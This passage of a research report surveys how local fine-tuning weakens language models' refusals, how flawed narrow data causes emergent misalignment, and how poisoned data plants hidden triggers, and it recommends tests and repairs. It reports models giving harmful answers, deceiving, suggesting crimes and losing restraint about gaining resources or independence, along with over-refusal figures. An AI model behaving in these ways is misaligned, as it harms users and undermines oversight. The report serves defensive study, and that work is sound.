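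A hospital that tunes a model to answer in one fixed format may therefore run less risk than one that tunes it on varied questions from staff. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on MedQA can interfere with refusals too, so a medical dataset is not safe by default.

Results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model, data and settings but a different random seed, the results typically differed by 5 percentage points, and once by 26. A fine-tuning procedure that preserved refusals once may not do so again, so each new version needs its own test.

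### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent losses in refusal behavior. They tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. They used each model as the vendor released it and made two versions with extra safety tuning, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The table gives attack success rates for full fine-tuning and for LoRA.

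| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 extra | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
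| Qwen 2.5, 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only about 25 updates of the weights. Llama 3.1 with 256 extra safety examples had a perfect score before tuning, refusing everything, but ended up less safe than the released version under both methods.

With full fine-tuning, the accompanying loss of general ability was more serious than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call it mild. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, the released Llama 3.1 fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. An office would probably notice that such a model was broken. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the model still scored 65% on MMLU but complied with 45% of harmful requests. That model is more worrying in practice because its users would have little reason to suspect a problem.

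Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few examples were responsible, and found that choosing the data carefully reduced the harm but did not come close to preventing it. An example conflicts with safety if its gradient, the direction in which it would move the model's weights, points the same way as that of a harmful example. With one ranking method, the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least still produced attack success rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second ranking gave 62% to 71%, and in one case the selected examples did more damage than random ones.

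### Scoring the risk of each example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, had much more success in telling risky examples from safe ones. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety data. The change in weights gave them a "danger direction" in the first copy and a "safety direction" in the second. They then calculated how a single training example *z* would move the weights:

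risk(*z*) = Σₘ (*u*ₘ · *d*ₘ − *u*ₘ · *s*ₘ)

Here *u*ₘ is the direction in which the example moves the *m*-th grid of weights, and *d*ₘ and *s*ₘ are the danger and safety directions for that grid. All three have length 1, so each product ranges from −1 to 1 and is larger when the two directions are closer. If the product is 0.8 for danger and 0.6 for safety, that grid adds 0.2 to the example's risk.

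To test the score, they ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca, took five groups of 1,000 from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. On Dolly, the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. For Llama 3.1, they ran from 80% down to 5%. The rates fell at every step in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with one of 12 for two earlier gradient-based methods.

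The safest thousand examples did little damage here, which seems to contradict the results of Guo and colleagues. The training settings are a likely reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues tested their low-conflict examples in a setup where 100 random ones already raised the rate above 60%. Harsh training may damage refusals whatever the data, so the choice of examples may matter more when training is gentler. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two papers also used different benchmarks and ways of ranking examples.

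Rankings made with Qwen3-8B also worked for a model four times larger, where the riskiest group gave a rate of 29% and the safest gave 2%. A vendor could therefore score a customer's data on a small model before tuning a larger one.

### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca barely affected Llama 3.1's refusals, raising its average harm score only from 1.01 to 1.13. The score reached 2.82 when they instead used harmless questions that the original model tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples.

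One proposed explanation is that the model learns to answer instead of refusing, and that this habit spreads from harmless questions to harmful ones. Researchers tested this with four sets of 100 questions that had identical answers but different wording. Before tuning, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four sets. After tuning on each set, its harm scores on separate harmful requests were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Harm scores rose with the initial refusal rate, which fits the explanation, although each result comes from a single run. The effect was small when the model could learn a narrow exception for the training questions instead of becoming more willing to answer in general.

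This matters for local retraining because unwanted refusals are an obvious reason to tune a model. Suppose a poisons unit has a chatbot that refuses to discuss lethal doses, so staff write 500 correct answers to such questions and train the model on them. The data are legitimate, but they closely resemble the type that did the most damage in these experiments. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test real clinical data, so the effect may not be as large.

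A routine check of the tuned model might not reveal the change, because the damaged Llama 3.1 refused 3.5% of 200 ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before tuning. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to the training data did not reliably repair the damage.

### Why refusals break so easily

One explanation is that safety tuning mainly controls the first few words of an answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by forcing models with weakened refusals to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". With no further training, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 35% for one version of Llama 3.1 and from 60% to 2% for another. This is good evidence that the models could still refuse, but the opening words don't fully explain the problem, since 35% of attacks on the first version still succeeded.

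To look for the change inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained it on the original model and used it unchanged on all 138 tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as it had in the original model. Just before the answer began, the separation shrank to 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals and to 87% in the others.

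So these models still contain information about the harm, but it has less influence on how the answer starts. This differs from the way an X-ray model might lose its skill with an old scanner. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the weaker refusals. Guo and colleagues did intervene, by copying internal numbers from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying those of the final layer recovered 97% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where the damage had started.

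Another explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. The risk scores are the best evidence for this, because they predicted which examples would do the most damage. The low-conflict test by Guo and colleagues suggests that overlap with harmful data is not the only cause, because even the examples with the least overlap were not safe under their settings.

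A third view is that the weights drift as training continues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and found that it moved steadily along the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score, where higher is safer, fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. The model seems able to drift somewhat before its refusals collapse. Larger datasets produced more drift and lower scores.

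These explanations are compatible. Each training example can push the weights further, some more than others, and the result can show up in the first words of the answer. The evidence for the last part is strongest, because the opening-phrase test changed behaviour directly. It is less clear why ordinary data push the weights towards unsafe behaviour. All the 2026 experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so the effect may differ in the largest commercial models.

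### Medical, military and company models

Few controlled before-and-after tests use data from real workplaces. In medicine, the closest substitute is a comparison of published models by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They wrote 1,100 dangerous medical requests, on topics such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and measured how often each model gave unsafe content.

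Meta's Llama 3.1 gave unsafe content for 1.6% of requests, while three medical models of the same size and family did so for 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. The gap was small for Qwen 2.5, where the general model gave unsafe content for 20.7% of requests and a medical one for 22.6%. These figures don't isolate the effect of medical training, because the models' developers used different data and methods, and some may have done little safety tuning.

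Other tests gave different results, even for the same model family. UltraMedical had the 61.2% rate, but *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts. It found the opposite for three other medical families. *MedRiskEval* (2025) reports that MediPhi, a set of small medical models, still refused nearly 100% of unsafe general requests. These results show that medical fine-tuning doesn't always destroy refusals, but a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

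Some of the weakness predates the medical training. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) gives sample answers in which four general models accept a dangerous healthcare request before any tuning. A hospital should therefore test the vendor's model as well as its own version.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison of a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning for military use. It comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military language models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the test questions, and EdgeRunner's military-tuned version refused 96.7%. The fine-tuning barely changed the refusal rate, although the company wanted to lower it.

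There is even less evidence about office models. *SafeMERGE* (2025) cites a study of safety loss in models tuned for telecoms, and the Dolly and coding experiments resemble some company uses. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Mistral's Ministral-8B complied with 24% of harmful requests before tuning and with 77% to 92% after training on coding instructions. A company that tunes a model on its own code may therefore also weaken the model's refusals.

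### What refusal tests miss

A refusal test measures how a model responds to harmful requests. How much the result matters depends on who can use the model. Suppose a clinic's public chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, and one in 1,000 includes a harmful request. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 40%, harmful answers increase from about one every five months to four a month. For a model that only ward staff can use, the increase would probably be smaller.

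In either setting, wrong answers to legitimate questions may cause more harm than weaker refusals. If the same chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of its other conversations, a refusal test would miss all of these cases, about 100 a month. A good refusal rate doesn't show that the medical advice is sound, though a drop in the rate may still be a useful warning that tuning has changed more than the operator intended. Flawed training data can also cause misbehaviour well beyond refusals.

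In military use, a request classed as harmful in a civilian benchmark may be part of a soldier's job. A demolition engineer needs to ask about explosives, and a medic may need to ask about nerve agents. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusing such questions endangers troops, and that closed military models should reach zero refusals. In the paper's main test, general-purpose models refused between 26% and 98% of 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans.

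Those rates overstate how often soldiers would be refused an answer, since the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, found that outright refusals were rare, with DeepSeek R1 refusing 1.3% of the benchmark's questions, compared with 26% of the veterans' questions. However, the refusals tended to involve high-stakes questions, such as when a soldier may engage a target or how to treat detainees, where a missing answer can do real damage.

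The complaint about vendors' refusals is therefore reasonable, even though it comes from a company with a product to sell. Aiming for zero refusals is harder to defend, because a dishonest user or someone with a captured device could get the same answers as an authorised soldier, unless the armed forces controlled access in some other way. Losing refusals by accident is worse than either policy, because nobody has decided which refusals to remove.

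### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the operator's training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without these safety examples, the harmfulness rate after tuning was 31.8%. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, it was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. That is a useful reduction, but the original model's rate was 5.5%, and using more than 250 examples made little further difference.

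The vendor could supply the examples, so an operator would not have to write or even see them. The main danger is a model that refuses too much. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 harmless questions paired only with refusals. The model then refused every harmful request, but also every ordinary instruction in a separate test. When they used 154 different refusals instead of one, it still refused 67% of ordinary instructions. Their training was far more extreme than adding a few hundred refusals to a large dataset, but it shows why the added examples should include sensitive questions with proper answers, and why a tool should test for both unwanted and missing refusals.

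### Gentler training and the original prompt format

An operator can also reduce the damage by changing the weights less, most obviously by lowering the learning rate (the step size η in the basic training rule). Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally made refusals weaker. In one test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, full fine-tuning on even the riskiest 1,000 examples gave an attack success rate of only 11% when the learning rate was one-tenth of that used by Guo and colleagues. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference between their results.

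LoRA helped greatly with small datasets. For the released Llama 3.1, Guo and colleagues measured a rate of 2.4% after 100 examples with LoRA, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate rose to 44.8% after 5,000 examples. Using a different benchmark, Cao and colleagues found rates of 34% to 59% after 1,600 Alpaca examples. A LoRA adapter is therefore a sensible default, but an office with thousands of examples can't rely on it to preserve refusals.

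Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that seeks weights that can change slightly with little effect on the error. With 100 examples, it cut the rate for the released Qwen 2.5 from 64% to 33%, but for Llama 3.1 only from 75% to 63%. With 5,000 examples, it made almost no difference to either model. It also needs extra computation at each step, so it is a poor default.

The model may learn less from the operator's examples if training is gentler. A no-code tool could start with a low learning rate, raise it only if the model fails to improve on the new task, and test refusals after each attempt.

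Keeping the original prompt format is even easier, because a tool can automatically add the markers a chat model expects between the user's message and its answer. But this offers little protection by itself. Cao and colleagues used each model's own format in every run, and 84 of the 138 tuned models still had weaker refusals. Qi and colleagues used the same standing instructions in training and testing and still saw large losses.

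### Constraining the update

A more targeted method is to block changes in directions that matter for refusals. If *v* is such a direction with length 1, and training would change the weights by Δ, the tool can subtract the part that lies along *v*:

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · *v*) *v*

In a model with two weights, if *v* = (1, 0) and Δ = (0.8, 0.6), the remaining change is (0, 0.6). The model still learns from the operator's data, but only in directions perpendicular to *v*. This works only if the vendor has found the right directions, and the model can't learn any part of the new skill that requires changes along them.

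*RefusalGuard* takes a related approach, trying to preserve the internal structure behind refusals during training. It reports low attack success rates and competitive task performance after tuning Llama 3.1 on MedQA and on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions. Elastic weight consolidation uses a similar idea, protecting the weights that mattered to an old task, and its mixed results on medical images are a reason for caution. An operator could not find the directions to protect, so the vendor would have to build the method into the tool. Before releasing a model, vendors can also try to make its weights resist unwanted changes.

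Alternatively, a vendor could filter the data by calculating risk scores and either warning about the riskiest examples or removing them. But the operator may need those examples. In the poisons unit, a filter might delete the answers about lethal doses that staff had written. Flagging such examples for review and testing the result would be better.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Repairing models after tuning has produced the largest improvements. Guo and colleagues took models damaged by 100 harmless examples and trained them on 10 safety examples, which cut the attack success rate to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. These results look much better than those from mixing, perhaps because the refusals came last, but the experiments used different models and judges.

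The repair sometimes damaged other skills. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a text, one fully tuned version of Llama 3.1 lost 11 percentage points and one of Qwen 2.5 lost 13. Models tuned with LoRA lost less than 1 point on each of the three general tests. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless questions, which is the most obvious risk of the repair. A rate of 0% also gives little assurance that the model will stay safe if someone tunes it again, since their models had also started at 0%.

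*SafeMERGE* proposes another kind of repair, merging selected layers of the tuned model with layers from a safer one. This is better suited to a vendor with access to both sets of weights than to an operator. Forcing each answer to begin with an apology, as in the opening-phrase test, would not work as a permanent repair because the model would also apologise in response to harmless requests.

### Defaults for a no-code tool

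The best-supported default is to train an adapter at a low learning rate with the original prompt format, then run a short round of repair training on examples from the vendor. These examples should include both refusals and proper answers to sensitive questions. Both steps can run without any decision by the operator, and the adapter makes it easy to return to the original model.

The tool should then compare the tuned model with the original on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. Testing 330 harmful requests at five seconds each would take less than half an hour. A hospital or military version needs questions from its own field, written by people who know which answers are legitimate. If the attack success rate rises by more than a preset limit, the tool should keep the old model in service.

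Cao and colleagues' probe could make the check faster, because it doesn't require the model to write any answers. Its readings just before the answer ranked tuned versions of the same model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. It would be less reliable as a live alarm, because it flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources when it read the end of the request and used the original threshold. A vendor could use it as an early warning during training, but should still run the full test on any model that passes before anyone uses that model.

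## Flawed narrow data that changes behaviour on other tasks

Bad training answers can change how a language model behaves on subjects that the training data didn't cover. If a clinic tunes a chatbot on wrong health advice, the chatbot will give patients wrong health advice, but it may also start suggesting crimes to a user who asks how to earn some money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means giving malicious, dangerous or deceptive answers to harmless questions.

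Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice until it answered harmless questions badly, but they saw no strong change in its responses to a standard set of harmful requests.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers gave no warning of them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

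Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users give a legitimate reason for requesting them, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control showed that flawed code alone could not explain the result. It seemed to matter whether a well-meaning assistant could have written the answer.

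The size of the effect depends on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer because the answers did not influence the choice of questions.

### Wrong advice on health, law and cars

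Operators are unlikely to collect 6,000 samples of insecure code by accident, but they could more easily collect wrong advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at OpenAI of how training on wrong advice affects a model. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 test questions.

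Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect datasets made the model misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Health questions made up 23% of the test, so the model fine-tuned on bad health advice was partly tested on the subject it was trained on, but that overlap can't explain the result for car advice.

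Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. A reviewer would notice advice never to see a doctor, but might well approve a plausible answer with one wrong detail.

The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This version had no safety training to lose, so emergent misalignment is more than the loss of refusals that can follow training on harmless data.

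Turner and colleagues (2025) built three datasets that many later experiments use: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the medical answers, which a rushed clerk could have written. It tells a would-be blood donor that a new exercise routine disqualifies them.

After Turner and colleagues retrained a model with 14 billion weights on data like this, it gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers still made sense. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and says that a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough to cause it. Training only an adapter therefore does not prevent the problem.

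### How many wrong answers it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, compared with 75% for code.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the rise in more detail by tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions from Turner's dataset and replacing a growing share of the correct answers with harmful ones. One test used new medical questions. Another measured whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task needed. The table shows how far this self-restraint fell, in percentage points, compared with a model tuned only on correct answers.

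| Share of harmful training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Fall in self-restraint, reasoning off | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Fall in self-restraint, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

With "reasoning on", the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful training answers rose, although the 5-point fall at 25% was too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning on, the same weights looked almost unchanged until nine in ten training answers were harmful. Kaplan tested shares of 1%, 5% and 7.5% with reasoning on and found no measurable change.

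A small amount of reasoning masked most of the effect. In a separate run on the model trained on 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the fall in self-restraint from 21 points to 5. The written reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so the model did not appear to be concealing a bad plan.

Operators in the field may switch reasoning off to save time or battery power. A model that passed its tests with reasoning on could then behave much worse.

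### Wrong answers that share a topic

Diluting bad data with good data can also leave a problem that appears only in certain conversations. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the team changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

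Training on insecure code produced a stronger version of the same pattern. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some of this misbehaviour remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

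The control dataset with legitimate requests had a similar weakness when used to tune a newer model. After tuning on it, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise.

A hospital's errors could cluster in the same way if, for example, all the wrong answers came from one outdated guideline on blood thinners. The effect might be weaker or absent, because an old dosing rule is far less blatant than poisoned recipes. However, a check that never mentions blood thinners would be a poor test of whether the effect occurs.

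### Reversing the effect with correct data

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after tuning on insecure code and trained it on only about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, cut the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after the further training.

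Rao and colleagues first saw an even faster recovery, with forty safe examples sharply reducing misalignment in a model tuned on risky financial advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model may have been responding to the change in style as much as to the better advice.

More good data does help. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the insecure-code model tested by Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned answers to standard questions about 0.1% of the time. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, which is low but still above the original model's rate of zero.

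A local team is probably safer correcting the wrong answers and starting again from the vendor's weights than training a damaged model further. Starting again also removes the wrong medical facts, which further training on another subject might leave in place.

### Features linked to bad characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to investigate why training GPT-4o on bad car advice can lead it to suggest bank robbery. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

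The team compared the model before and after training on wrong answers and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested each one by steering, which changes the internal numbers while the model is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

*h* is the set of internal numbers at one layer, *v* is the feature's direction, and *c* sets the strength and sign of the push. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the badly tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other influential features were linked to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

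The proposed explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its first training, on vast amounts of text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers then strengthens anything that makes such answers more likely, including a malicious or mocking character. Strengthening that character also strengthens its other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

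Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model simply turns into an evil character. They used the untuned model's internal numbers to measure how far each test question lay from the training data. The tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing only the format of the data, from medical advice to program code or from code to advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

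A fix for one model can harm another. In one study, removing a model's internal direction associated with misalignment cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3% in a model tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in a model tuned on insecure code instead raised the medical-advice model's rate to 15.3%.

Both sets of results can be right. The steering tests are good evidence that character-like features can cause misalignment, because changing the features changed the behaviour. But Li and colleagues' measurements and the fishing-trip result don't fit the idea of a single evil persona that takes over every conversation.

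### Replications and newer models

Training on insecure code does not reliably make models misaligned on other tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned. Part of that difference comes from the test, because its questions about harm and safety overlap with medicine. On a separate test of truthfulness, seven of the 12 got worse.

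Stopping training early worked well for code, because the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. A lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o tuned on code.

The broadest test of recent models is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open-weight models on 13 flawed datasets and measured eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that tuning used up:

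shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The shift is the increase in a model's rate of misbehaviour after tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaves 20% of the time before tuning and 60% after has a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all datasets, the shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its shift may be due to reduced competence.

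The evidence does not show that newer models are immune. Gemma 4 shifted little on average, but it shifted by 0.43 in deception. Qwen3.8 may have escaped the effect because of its unusual design, in which the LoRA adapters left a large part of the network unchanged. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from code.

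### Would a hospital's records do this?

These findings may not apply to real operators' data, because researchers made these datasets bad on purpose. They had language models write wrong medical answers, often for every question in the set. A hospital's archive is mostly correct, and its errors are a mix of slips, outdated rules and misread notes.

Experiments with real human errors support the objection. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong maths solutions, vulnerable code from public projects and flawed answers from a general question-and-answer site. Some of the models became misaligned, but those models also produced garbled text. Among models that wrote coherently, misalignment stayed below 1%. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and correct human data had nearly the same effect as flawed data. However, none of the datasets consisted of wrong medical advice, and the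 team does not rule out misalignment from other human data.

The mixture results also suggest that scattered errors at a low rate would probably make the model less accurate without changing its character. If 3% of a hospital's 6,000 stored answers are wrong, that is 180 wrong answers, about an eighth of the 1,500 that produced mild misalignment in GPT-4o.

A systematic mistake, by contrast, can make every training answer bad, just as in the experiments. For example, a teaching hospital might keep a file for nursing students that pairs each question with a right and a wrong answer, and someone might export the wrong column. A team might also train a model on bad answers deliberately. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model trained to produce convincing bad advice for testing medical students.

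Software could screen the data before training, but it is not yet dependable. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to read a dataset and predict whether training on it would cause a given kind of misbehaviour. The best model had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A method that combined an AI's reading of the data with records of earlier training runs reached 0.80. Removing the examples it flagged usually improved later models on multiple-choice tests, but had little clear benefit in open conversation. For the nursing file, a person who reads 50 random answers would do better than the software.

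### Questions to ask before and after tuning

A local team can test for emergent misalignment without access to the model's weights. It needs about 30 questions unrelated to the tuning task, such as how to make money quickly, what to do when bored, or what the model would do if it ruled the world. The team asks the original and tuned models these questions with identical settings, and someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer compares the results.

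Given the fishing-trip result, some questions should also resemble the training data. A hospital could ask how to settle an argument between two pharmacists, or put an everyday question into the template its staff used for the training examples. If the model can reason before answering, the team should run the whole set of questions both with and without reasoning.

As with the 30-case X-ray test, thirty answers will reveal a large change but can easily miss a small one. If the tuned model gives a misaligned answer 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 26%. Kaplan used 30 questions in six wordings each, asked each one twice, and could detect changes of 3 to 11 percentage points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. The vendor could supply a longer set and a second model to score the answers. This would suit a clinic better than a unit with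 no connection.

The team should record which kinds of answers got worse, as well as how many answers did, because lies about facts need a different response from rudeness. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale.

If the tuned model encourages a crime or a dangerous act that the original did not, the original should stay in service while someone rereads the training answers. It makes sense to start with the examples most similar to the questions the model answered badly, since Li and colleagues found the effect was strongest there.

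## Deliberately poisoned data and shared updates

Local retraining lets an adversary change a model without breaking into the computer that runs it. An enemy can influence what a drone's camera films, a hospital may download documents that outsiders wrote, and an office may install an adapter that a stranger trained. Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data to corrupt the model. Accidental tagging errors can do similar damage, but an adversary can choose the errors that are most harmful and hardest to notice.

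The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concludes that attacks requiring full access to a model are unlikely to be practical against protected military systems. Poisoning through camouflage or deception does not require such access, and the study treats it as an inherent risk of retraining on data from operations where an enemy is present.

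### Lower accuracy and hidden triggers

Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. If someone swaps the tags on many training examples of launchers and trucks, the retrained detector will confuse the two, and a test on correctly tagged examples should reveal the problem.

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to find. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, and then gives the result the attacker wants. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging from faint visual patterns to specific words and writing styles.

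A trigger can work even if every tag is correct. Suppose an enemy repeatedly lets a drone film trucks that carry a distinctive marking, and the crew correctly tags them as trucks. The retrained detector may learn to identify trucks by the marking and then miss a launcher that carries it. A held-out test set with no marked launchers would not reveal the problem. The National Academies consider testing for every possible trigger intractable.

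### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously measured poison by its share, which implied that a bigger dataset would dilute it. The paper's team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

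Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

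Anthropic limits this finding to simple triggers and low-stakes behaviour. It is also about initial training, which operators don't do. However, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present. This formula fitted their results:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

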